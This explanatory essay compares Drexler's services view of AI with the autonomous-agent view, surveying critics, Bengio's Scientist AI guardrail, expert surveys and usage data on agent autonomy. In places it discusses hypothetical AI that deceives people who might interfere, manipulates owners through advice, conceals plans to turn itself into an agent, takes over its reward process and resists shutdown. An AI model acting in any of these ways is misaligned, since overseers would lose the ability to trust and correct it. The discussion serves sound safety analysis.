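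People then pick a mission or ask for revisions, with AI advisers to point out problems and clarify the trade-offs. Execution divides the chosen mission into limited jobs, such as designing the landing legs to a certain weight by a certain date. The system that does this job can have any level of intelligence, because only its authority and resources are limited. Assessment tracks the results and reports them to the planners. If the legs break in a drop test, the planners may change the legs or the whole lander.

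Drexler thought this arrangement largely removes the problem of corrigibility, or getting an AI system to accept correction. An agent with a fixed goal may resist having that goal changed. In the Moon project, the plan already includes steps for revising the plan, and a new goal is just another prompt to a planning model.

Drexler accepted that a single agent may be efficient and harmless for narrow tasks with quick decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game. The last minutes of the lander's descent would probably need such an agent. He recommended the four-part organisation for long projects that take many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He also stressed that the four parts are roles, and that one very capable AI model could fill all of them. The organisation therefore doesn't require narrow components, but it relies on the critic to find fault honestly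 with a plan that another copy of the same model may have written.

A reader of the 2023 essay questioned how much control people would have by choosing among proposals. Picking one proposal out of four billion conveys about 32 bits, or four bytes, about what the chooser wants, since 2³² is roughly four billion. A proposal for an advanced project would run to at least thousands of bytes, so almost everything in the winning plan would come from the planner. The reader suggested repeated feedback instead. If people compared the same four billion proposals two at a time, with each pair shaped by earlier answers, they would supply two billion bits.

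Drexler's organisation allows for repeated revision, which partly answers this. But no human staff could make two billion comparisons, or even read four billion proposals, so AI critics and advisers would have to do most of the judging. People would keep control only to the extent that those systems judged as people would. Drexler expected AI models to become good at predicting human approval, and his proposal depends on their doing so.

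Another commenter pointed out that a system can defend its goals even when its parts have no stake in them. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies have many components, and their goals can be very hard to change. Drexler's comparison with human institutions is open to this objection because institutions often continue bad projects despite evidence against them. He could answer that people can design the roles of AI components more precisely than those of employees with careers to protect. That is plausible but needs to be shown for particular designs.

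Soares objected to splitting the work into services. He expected that this would either lose what is essential to intelligence, leaving the services too weak to matter, or put so much general intelligence into one service that it would raise the whole problem of controlling an agent again. In the Moon project, that service would probably be the planner. Drexler can reply that a planner that only produces documents has no power to carry them out. Whether that is enough depends on how well the people and critics who review its plans can recognise one with a hidden purpose.

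### What language models changed

Drexler finished the 2019 report before OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model that now looks weak. In 2023, he compared the report section by section with what had happened since. He thought the general picture held up well, but he conceded several points.

He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions, depending on its instructions. He took this to mean that general ability can support narrow roles, which keeps the idea of services but drops the claim that each would come from a narrow system. Language models weakened his argument about complexity more, because if one model can have such a broad range of skills, building one agent that does everything is not nearly as hard as he had supposed. He wrote that they undercut this argument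 significantly, though not decisively.

Drexler also conceded that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. He expected the most versatile services to become functionally equivalent to general agents that do what people want. Users would then see much the same behaviour under either view. The views would still differ on the system's internal structure, because Drexler expected separate components and bounded tasks to give people better ways to monitor and correct it.

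In 2019, it seemed that AI systems might need long training in humanlike environments to learn about the world, and might pick up humanlike goals on the way. He was encouraged that language models learned a great deal from text without acting at all. This is less reassuring as developers go on to train the same models by having them carry out long tasks.

Drexler is more confident in his more recent essays. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025) repeats that he had "no idea of the potential strength and generality" of language models in 2019, but maintains that the broader picture is intact. It says that general AI models now act as coordinators that pass work to specialised ones, so generality itself becomes a specialised role. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* claims that events have continued in the direction he anticipated: compound systems have become dominant, coordination among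 AI models is central, and products that companies call "agentic" mostly organise work on assigned tasks instead of pursuing goals of their own.

Some of this is easy to confirm. The coding system that fixed the tax bug runs on fixed weights, starts on request and stops when finished, much as the report described. The evidence for the wider trend is less solid. The retrospective cites a 2024 statement from Berkeley AI Research that compound systems increasingly produce the best results. *Orchestrating Intelligence* supports its account of the industry with an AI-written summary that Drexler said he had not checked and told readers not to cite as fact. One commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, complained that an overview of Drexler's ideas was mostly vague metaphors that explained no mechanism.

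The claim about goals is also much harder to verify than the claim about structure. Anyone can count the AI models in a compound system and see which one gives instructions to the others, but this doesn't show whether they are all working towards a goal that no user assigned.

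## Positions between the two

Some researchers accept Drexler's account of how AI will develop at first but expect agents to dominate eventually. Others think many limited agents could combine into a general system that no one designed. Some think large AI models resemble institutions more than minds. Another group expects current methods to produce agents and proposes building systems that are not agents.

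### Services first, then agents

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report in 2019, expected services to come first because they can work with less computing power. He expected integrated systems to overtake them later, citing the history of deep learning. Engineers used to build image recognition from separate stages, for example one that found edges and another that combined the edges into shapes. They then got better results from end-to-end training, in which a single network learns to label images directly. Much the same happened with language. Shah thought that on any particular task, one opaque system with enough data, computing power and size would outperform a collection of services whose parts people could understand.

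Drexler replied that a broad range of tasks has no single goal to train towards. Organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct connections, so separate components can learn them, and many services can reuse each component. Shah agreed that a modular system would cope better with situations unlike its training, but he suspected that these fields look separate mainly because human minds are limited.

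Two years later, he wrote that at any given time, compound systems (structured collections of components) do the most complex tasks that anyone can automate, while integrated systems take over the tasks that compound systems did before. He expected this to continue until AI was slightly past human level. If he is right, the most ambitious AI projects will nearly always use compound systems, so the present success of compound systems is weak evidence that integrated systems won't replace them.

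Shah also treated integration and goals as separate questions. He thought an integrated system might well stay specialised for a bounded task and never search for long-term plans, though he worried that training could produce an internal process with its own aims. He imagined one service that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another that carries out the next step. Together they could run a project of any length, and he first claimed that the pair would have none of the drives that instrumental convergence predicts. A commenter asked what would stop the planner, if asked to cure cancer, from writing a plan that included deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah withdrew the claim and suggested that the drives would then be in the plan, which people could read before using it. The commenter had already pointed out that someone in a hurry could skip reading it.

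In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo accepts a similar order of events but gives more reasons to expect agents with open-ended goals. He sums up his objection as a dilemma much like Soares's: powerful services are hard to make safe, and weak ones are hard to combine into a system that rivals a unified agent.

He doubted that many complex tasks divide neatly. To write his essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another did the writing. A general system might still contain modules, but training could produce better ones than people can design or even understand. Calling those modules services would offer little reassurance, because one could equally call each lobe of the human brain a service.

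Ngo also observed that people use mostly the same mental faculties for very different tasks. If many services need the same faculties, putting them in one system is more efficient, and it is better still if that system picks up new tasks quickly without retraining. He thought the result would be the kind of general agent people were already worried about.

Even a successful collection of services might become more like an agent. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategy or another's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It might then combine the systems and give them an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo also expected that something would have to choose and combine services for new tasks. This overseer would need broad knowledge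 and would have to run for very long periods, so he found it much harder to believe that its goals would stay bounded. Drexler could divide the overseer into services too, but that again raises the question of whether divided systems can compete.

Ngo's point about shared faculties has proved more accurate than the order of developments he expected. He thought AI might replace most lawyers by learning to imitate them from court documents, long before any system was general. Instead, general language models arrived while most lawyers still had their jobs, and Matthew Barnett later proposed updating CAIS to account for such models. But these models don't confirm Ngo's inference from generality to agency, since they can learn new tasks quickly and still usually stop when the work is done.

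### General intelligence as a patchwork

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers a network of agents that can together do all the tasks people routinely do, although no single agent can do them all. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, call such a network patchwork AGI. They think it is plausible enough to need its own safeguards, but don't claim that it must come before a single general system.

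Their example is a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary. Together, the agents can produce the report even if none of them could do so alone.

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a precedent, but their patchwork of agents could be less orderly than his organisation. In his Moon project, people assign the roles and choose the plan. The patchwork could form without anyone doing either, as agents from different companies find each other through shared communication protocols and buy the skills they lack. It might grow slowly, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better program for distributing tasks. It might even hire people for narrow jobs while setting the objectives itself.

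General intelligence could emerge in a group of agents without anyone noticing, because no individual agent would pass a test for it. The researchers therefore recommend tracking which tasks groups of agents can do that their members can't do alone. They also recommend mapping which agents communicate and looking for stable, closely connected clusters, which they call "intelligence cores".

The patchwork could also have goals that none of its members has. Tomašev and colleagues compare it to a corporation, which philosophers sometimes describe as a group agent with beliefs and motives distinct from those of its employees. The network as a whole could then have individuality and world-directed goals, even if every component were a bounded service. The comparison makes this conceivable, but we can't infer from it how often networks of AI agents would develop such goals.

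Their argument that no single system is general enough has already weakened. They wrote that most AI models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours, but METR later estimated a far higher limit for Claude Mythos Preview. Their financial report example is also outdated, because one AI model with a good harness can now search, read documents and run code. Their economic argument doesn't depend on these limits, since businesses may still send routine work to cheaper specialised agents even if a frontier model could do all of it.

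They also mention that the agents could be copies of one AI model, which they expect would reduce conflict within the group. The patchwork would also be more uniform, because its members would differ only in their tools, instructions and contexts. Whether it would amount to a unitary agent depends on how far the copies cooperate, which Daniel Kokotajlo has also written about.

### AI as a social technology

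Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, reject any comparison between large models and minds. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which builds on their work with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, they call it a "category error" to regard the models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare the models to libraries and languages, and above all to markets and bureaucracies.

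Their argument relies on coarse-graining, which means reducing something complicated to a simpler representation that keeps its important features. Macaques do this with power by exchanging signals of submission that roughly reflect who would beat whom, so they don't have to remember every fight. Prices do the same for a market. A buyer who sees that tin has become expensive can use less of it without knowing what happened at the mine. A language model is a similar simplification of an enormous body of text.

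On this account, someone who asks a language model for advice on a tenancy dispute is indirectly consulting the many people who wrote about such disputes. Farrell and Shalizi think the conversation gives a misleading impression of a single adviser. People have also long spoken of nations, bureaucracies and markets as if they had intentions. Farrell and Shalizi also point out that frontier language models are so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals, which means the models learn little from today's users.

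This comparison with institutions is less reassuring about control than about motives. Farrell and Shalizi themselves describe markets and bureaucracies as often indifferent, and sometimes harmful, to the people they affect. They deny that such institutions have intentions, while Tomašev and colleagues use corporations to explain how a group can have motives of its own. This disagreement is partly about words. In Soares's behaviourist sense of "want", a corporation wants to reach its sales target if it keeps finding new ways to reach it, whether or not it has an inner life.

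A more substantial difficulty is that developers now also train models to complete long tasks, which can strengthen patterns of action that no author wrote down. The account works very well for models trained only to predict human writing, but it explains less about models that have also had this training.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) largely accept the agent view's forecast. They observe that leading companies are trying to build general agents, and expect current training methods to give such agents goals that nobody intended. One source is imitating people, which also concerned Drexler. Another is training by reward, which they illustrate with a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. Once the bear is strong enough to take the fish, it no longer has a reason to do the tricks. A capable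 AI agent might similarly take control of the process that assigns its rewards and then try to prevent anyone from switching it off.

Scientist AI is a proposed alternative to AI agents that would be trained to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would propose theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. People could use it for scientific research, including research on building more capable AI safely, or as a guardrail that checks the actions of agents built by someone else.

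Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the idea a more precise form. They call the central component the Predictor. For a statement y in a context x, it returns

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D),

where D is a fixed dataset. The right-hand side is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that y deserves after one starts with a prior judgement and updates it on the data.

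Two requirements are meant to stop the Predictor from acquiring goals. The first is that the dataset treats a statement as something someone said, which may or may not be true. *AI Safety* (2026), which places Scientist AI within a wider safety system, gives the example of a company that declares its product safe. The dataset records that the company said so, and the Predictor estimates whether the product is safe. Expressions of human desires are likewise treated as facts to explain instead of behaviour to copy. The second requirement is that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. For example, an election forecast must not earn a better score by influencing the vote.

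Any agency then belongs to separate code that people can inspect. If that code proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor estimates the harm the patch might do. The guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without the action, and blocks the action if the difference between their logarithms exceeds a threshold. Suppose the patch would raise the probability of a serious failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The odds would rise about tenfold, a difference of roughly 2.3 in natural logarithms, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would block the patch.

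Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause the harms they consider, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof relies on very few possible Predictors doing this and on training having no hidden tendency to favour those few. They argue that both conditions hold. The paper also gives requirements for converting ordinary sources into suitable data, but no finished method.

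Scientist AI's guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse, or honest errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't rule out using the Predictor inside an agentic system. Soares's objection to oracles may therefore still apply, because code that repeatedly queries the Predictor for the best action, and then takes it, is an agent even if the Predictor isn't. The guardrail might still make that agent safer, provided the Predictor identifies the harm and the operator doesn't remove the check. The proposal therefore addresses what people should build, but gives little reason to expect that they will build it.

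The table compares the positions on the five properties. A dash marks a property that plays little part in the argument.

| Position | Individuality | Learning in use | Self-modification | Continuous existence | World-directed goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | Services first, integrated systems later | Possible, and a reason for concern | — | — | Uncertain, even for integrated systems |
| Ngo | A unified agent in the end | Yes, including quick mastery of new tasks | Yes, as agents seek to improve themselves | Long runs for an overseer | Likely |
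| Tomašev and colleagues | A network that may act as a group | — | Possible for the network as a whole | The network can outlast its members | Possible for the group |
| Farrell and Shalizi | No single mind behind the answers | Little, because retraining is infrequent | — | — | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | General agents by default, a separate Predictor by design | Not from the Predictor's own deployed answers | Not in the Predictor | Restricted by design | Likely by default, absent from the Predictor by design |

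### What AI experts believe

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked whether experts fall into camps on these questions. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements that Field had drawn from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

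Field found two clusters of correlated beliefs. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought future AI systems would be tools without their own goals also tended to think people could always turn them off and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Overall, 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without their own goals, and 51% expected these drives to emerge.

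These clusters are groups of beliefs, and an individual expert may not fit either one. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same respondents rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both.

Only 21% of respondents said they knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Of those, 29% expected AI to remain a tool without its own goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggested that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, but found no clear evidence that any reading changed their opinions.

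These percentages may not represent the views of AI experts in general, because the response rate was low and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The comparison between professions is weaker still, because it includes only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The nine statements were also mainly about goals, control and risk, and none described the view that a patchwork of bounded services would develop goals as a group.

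## Do markets and conflict favour autonomous agents?

An AI system that only gives advice may be safer than one that acts, but companies and armies could still prefer the one that acts. Karnofsky thought a tool could be extraordinarily useful, and Drexler thought general agents would add little to what services could already do. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents are worth more to their owners than tools are, and that they will become more intelligent than tools.

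### Acting without waiting

The economic half of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes up a fraction *p* of the time a process needs, then speeding up that step, however much, can make the whole process at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Suppose a person who checks a trading program's decisions accounts for half the delay before each trade. Improving the program can then at most double the trading speed, while a rival firm that removes the person has no such limit. As the program gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, and the owner gains more by removing them.

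The person may also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, people play with the help of programs. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

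Gwern's argument rests on the claim that people want results and that advice is only a substitute. Drivers, for example, want to reach their destination, preferably without driving. One of Gwern's commercial examples is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk, its lead author called the new system YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. However, the system still did only one job, recommending videos. Gwern also accepted that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the spread of agents, but expected the pressure towards them to remain.

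### What approval costs

Suppose the online shop with the tax bug now asks a coding system to move its site to a new payment provider, and the job takes 200 steps. If someone approves every step and each approval takes 5 minutes, the approvals alone take 16 hours 40 minutes. Approving only four milestones (the plan, a working test version, the transfer of customer records and the launch) would take 20 minutes.

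The difference matters more as AI improves. Suppose the system's own work takes 100 minutes and a new AI model halves that. If the shop approves every step, the total time falls from 18 hours 20 minutes to 17 hours 30 minutes, a saving of less than 5%. If it approves only four milestones, the total falls from 2 hours to 1 hour 10 minutes, a saving of more than 40%.

This is a strong reason to give the system autonomy within the task, but not to give it a goal that outlasts the task. Once the shop has approved the launch, the job is over, and a system that kept pursuing a goal afterwards would save the shop no more time. Fifty steps between check-ins do leave room for mistakes or more serious failures, but those could happen with a bounded agent too.

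Drexler's version of AI services has room for autonomous agents. He also distinguished three things people can do in an automated process: take part in it, guide it by setting objectives and judging results, and monitor it for danger. He argued that only taking part slows the process down, but he was writing about basic AI research. He expected applications that affect the world directly to need much more human involvement.

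### Choosing what to learn from

The second argument, which Gwern considered more important, is that a system that can choose its own actions will learn and reason better than one that can't, even if people only want answers from it.

Suppose a chemist needs to find, to within about a degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000°C at which a compound breaks down. Testing at random temperatures would take roughly a thousand tests. If the chemist instead chooses each test to halve the remaining range, ten are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For simple problems like this one, choosing examples this way reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

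Gwern finds similar gains at every level of a neural network's operation. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, an algorithm can select the most informative examples or search for a better network design. Outside the computer, a system can run experiments. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so there is almost nothing to learn from a record of its movements. An arm that tries its best guess and adjusts can improve. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves, and reached superhuman strength only by playing against itself.

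There is also a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool. Gwern adds the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The examples show that choosing actions helps learning. They are much weaker evidence about lasting goals, because Gwern counts so many things as actions. A translation system that concentrates on a difficult clause acts in this sense, as does a routine that halves a temperature range ten times and stops. Several of the gains also come during development, where Drexler would expect them. A development service can choose data and run experiments, then release a system that does neither.

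Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, replied to Gwern that agents and tools will specialise. He accepted that agents are useful, that people will build them and that humans need not always be in the loop. But he thought the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence was to train a very large AI model to predict a fixed body of data. In his account, 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into prediction, and a light additional layer turned the model into a chatbot. An agent could likewise get most of its ability from a model that is not itself an agent.

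The success of language models favours Barak over Gwern on where capability came from, at least up to GPT-3.5. Developers have since put more work into training models on long tasks, so Barak's figure may not describe current ones. His reply was not meant to rebut the economic argument, and it doesn't, because a product can get nearly all its ability from prediction and still act for its owner all day. A pure predictor also might not stay a tool. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

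### A tool that recommends an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described another route from tool to agent in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose the shop's owner asks a tool for the best plan to raise sales using whatever the shop has. The shop has some money, a few staff and the tool, which may be its most capable resource. The best plan could therefore be to let the tool set the prices and buy the advertising. Armstrong thought that for almost any goal, the best plan a smart enough tool could find would turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect, or it could happen because the plan has people consult the tool constantly and do what it recommends.

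A reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, since that would disobey the instruction. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan that would turn it into an agent, then stop. An instruction to stop the current program doesn't limit what its output later causes. Other readers wanted a definition of when a tool becomes an agent. Armstrong said he could construct a simple case in which his claim was true, but that working out how far it extended to real systems was a much longer project.

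He also worried that a tool might hide this part of its plan. Drexler's report has a partial answer, which depends on how developers score advice. Suppose an honest description of a plan worth £100,000 has a 50% chance of persuading the owner, while an exaggerated pitch for a plan worth £80,000 has a 90% chance. If training rewards the results of the advice, the honest description scores £50,000 on average and the exaggerated pitch £72,000, so training favours manipulation. If training instead rewards the value of a plan *given that the owner accepts it*, the scores are £100,000 and £80,000, and being more persuasive doesn't raise them.

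The second way of scoring removes a reason to mislead the owner, but Armstrong's main point still holds, because handing control to the tool may really be the most valuable plan. Drexler also expected that developers competing for customers would be tempted to offer the most appealing advice, even when it isn't honest.

Armstrong's argument matters even if no tool schemes, because people have already done what his tool would recommend by putting AI models into harnesses that let them act. One reader asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small addition seems like a good idea at the time.

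### What people delegate

The best data on this come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding system, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Each prompt led to about ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred. Expert users got about twelve actions from a prompt and novices about five, so the people who know a task best delegate more of it at a time.

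Most of these delegations are short. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of work between a prompt and the next stop lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. The rise was steady across model releases, which suggests that users were also becoming willing to let existing models do more.

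Users give Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience with it. By default, it asks permission for every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Claude Code also stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

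Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by other companies' software that runs on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%), as we would expect if approving each step becomes harder as the number of steps grows. An AI model made these judgements too, and it saw each call in isolation.

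Products differ more than these averages suggest. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents from public information, without testing them. It graded autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from operator (directing the work) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (only watching).

| Type of product | User's usual role during the work | Approval |
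|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants, including command-line tools | Operator to consultant | Some command-line tools ask before they edit files or run commands |
| Browser agents | Approver or observer | Some ask only before risky steps such as logging in or paying |
| Business agents, once deployed | Consultant to observer | The customer decides during set-up, and some agents then run without any |

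Business agents often start in response to an event, such as an incoming email, with no person present. A system that starts for each email, files it and stops is still performing bounded tasks, although starting without a person looks more like the agent view. Whether people can stop an agent is a bigger concern. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but found none for four that run autonomously.

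Adoption is growing mainly in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, carried out in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up AI agents in at least one part of the business, compared with 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Across all respondents, no more than 12% reported scaling up agents in any one business function. The share who attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI also stayed at 37%, so any commercial advantage of the kind Gwern described has yet to show up in this measure.

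The survey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. The system that fixed the tax bug meets that definition. These figures therefore show demand for autonomy within tasks, but they don't measure demand for systems with lasting goals. The Claude Code sessions fit Drexler's expectation that people will keep the larger decisions, but they come from interactive use, where a person is present by definition. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it called a substantial share of activity and where people are most likely to hand over the planning too.

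### Making money without end

Some goals, such as making money, have no natural end, unlike a task such as moving a payment system. Gwern wrote that investors want "a money pump" rather than excellent advice about a stock. One reader of Drexler's work made the same objection to services, arguing that they may supply everything the productive economy needs, but that someone who just wants a larger bank balance would value an agent that earns money by any available means with almost no supervision.

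Making money is a hard case for the services view because more resources are always useful for that goal, and being switched off always loses something. There is some evidence of demand for agents that pursue it, but it is weak. Staufer and colleagues give "make money" as an example of a high-level objective an agent should be able to pursue, but their inclusion test required only three tool calls in a row without help and a task described in general terms. Anthropic found a group of highly autonomous tool calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit, but couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

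A defender of services can divide the goal into fixed-term assignments. The owner might give a trading system £10,000, a list of permitted markets and a limit on losses, and renew the arrangement every three months. Only the owner then has the lasting goal of making more money. Renewal takes perhaps twenty minutes a quarter, so the time needed for approval is no longer much of an objection. The owner does give up profit outside the limits, for example from a new line of business that the system notices in the second week but has no authority to enter.

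Competition would therefore push owners to widen the limits more than to abolish the renewals. Many would keep some limits anyway, because they are liable for what the system does and could lose their own money. An owner who expects to escape the consequences has much less reason to keep them, and a few such owners may be enough to create dangerous agents even if most of the market buys services. Drexler expected people to build general agents despite their reduced value, so this possibility weakens the case for relying on the market for safety more than it weakens his forecast.

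### When delay loses

In war, a slower decision can mean defeat, and an army can't count on its enemies to keep people in charge. Gwern thought this pressure was already eroding human control. The US Air Force had trouble keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that the work was leading pilots to approve decisions without scrutinising them. By 2019, in Gwern's account, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards.

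Drexler agreed that speed would push armies to hand over tactical decisions to machines, such as guiding a missile or launching one in defence, just as it pushes trading firms to automate trades. He thought strategy was different, because the quality of a strategic decision matters more than its speed. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy includes an overwhelming response within a very short time. People can therefore deliberate slowly about a policy that machines carry out quickly. An AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also offer commanders excellent options to choose from. Drexler expected senior leaders to keep their authority, because giving it up would increase the risks and bring diminishing benefits.

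Critics replied that a rival who automated slightly more could act before the slower side had decided, so each side would want the ability to automate everything. A single system with all the information might also keep its actions consistent across several fronts. Others answered that officers would rather have many cheap drones than one highly capable machine, and that armed forces test weapons before using them, which favours systems that don't change after the test.

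Drexler is right that a fast response doesn't require a fast choice of strategy. But the distinction between tactics and strategy can break down when the stakes are highest. For example, a defensive launch is a tactical decision, but the other side may read it as the start of a war. Drexler also suggested that a commander short of time could scan a menu of options and make a gut choice, but then the system that wrote the menu has made most of the decision. His other suggestion was that the commander could approve in advance a strategy that allowed great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances, but that leaves the system to decide what the strategy means in a situation nobody foresaw.

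Conflict also creates demand for AI systems that resist interruption, which commerce mostly doesn't. A business loses nothing if its coding system stops as soon as someone cancels the job. But an army has reason to want weapons that keep operating without contact if its enemy can jam its signals, and weapons that are hard to call off if the enemy might forge an order to stop. Commanders can still limit such a mission to a certain area and a few hours, after which the weapon shuts itself down. Until then, the weapon would resist interruption and would have to distinguish enemy interference from a real order to stop.

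## One general AI model or many specialised components?

General AI models now provide many of the services for which Drexler had imagined specialised systems. Matthew Barnett tried to account for this in his 2023 update to CAIS. Drexler's report had given him the impression that developers would train a new AI model from scratch for each task in the economy, starting with the tasks that needed the least computing power and gradually automating the rest. He acknowledged that Drexler might not have meant this. Barnett thought the report had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to particular tasks with a little more training, called fine-tuning.

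He illustrated the difference with invented costs. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, automating 100 tasks costs $100 trillion, and companies will work through them slowly. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all 100 cost only about $1.1 trillion. Companies would then go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything.

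Barnett also expected that only a few companies could afford to train the best general models. A flaw in one model could then spread to every service built on it, though having so few developers might also make the technology easier to control. He considered this a major update to CAIS but not a contradiction. One reader recalled Drexler saying he could imagine the whole system of services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

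Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought Barnett was still giving Drexler too much credit. He wrote that AI could have developed into an economy of separate tools that people combine, but instead there were three big companies with three big models. Barnett replied that human assistants are also very general, yet people still divide work into specialised jobs. He expected specialised models to survive for a different reason, which is that small ones cost less to run. A company that only needed translations wouldn't pay for a model that could work as a chief executive.

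Drexler thought that general ability makes narrow roles easier to fill. To build the hospital's scan reader, developers can now take a general model, fine-tune it on scans, describe its role in the context and give it only the tools it needs. Drexler wrote that adapting models in this way improves performance, lowers costs and makes behaviour more reliable.

Kokotajlo is right about where the ability comes from, and Drexler is right that people can still organise it as services. But a general model in a narrow role still has the knowledge for other roles. A model assigned to read scans keeps to that job mostly because of its training, instructions and permissions, and much less because it can't do other work.

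### How a compound system divides a job

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which several instances of the company's Claude models research a question together. A lead instance makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts other instances, usually three to five at a time, and tells each one what to find, which tools and sources to use and where its task ends. These instances search at the same time and send back condensed findings. The lead combines the findings and starts more instances if there are gaps. Finally, another instance matches the claims in the report to their sources.

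Separate contexts are a large part of the benefit, because the lead doesn't have to hold everything the others have read. But it has to rely on their summaries, and they have to rely on its instructions. In an early version, the lead gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One instance investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Early versions also started as many as 50 instances for simple questions, so the engineers added rules about how much effort to spend on each kind of question. The lead waits for a whole set of instances to finish, and can't redirect one that goes wrong in the meantime.

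In Anthropic's internal tests, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 instances led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 instance by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and succeeded, while the single instance searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

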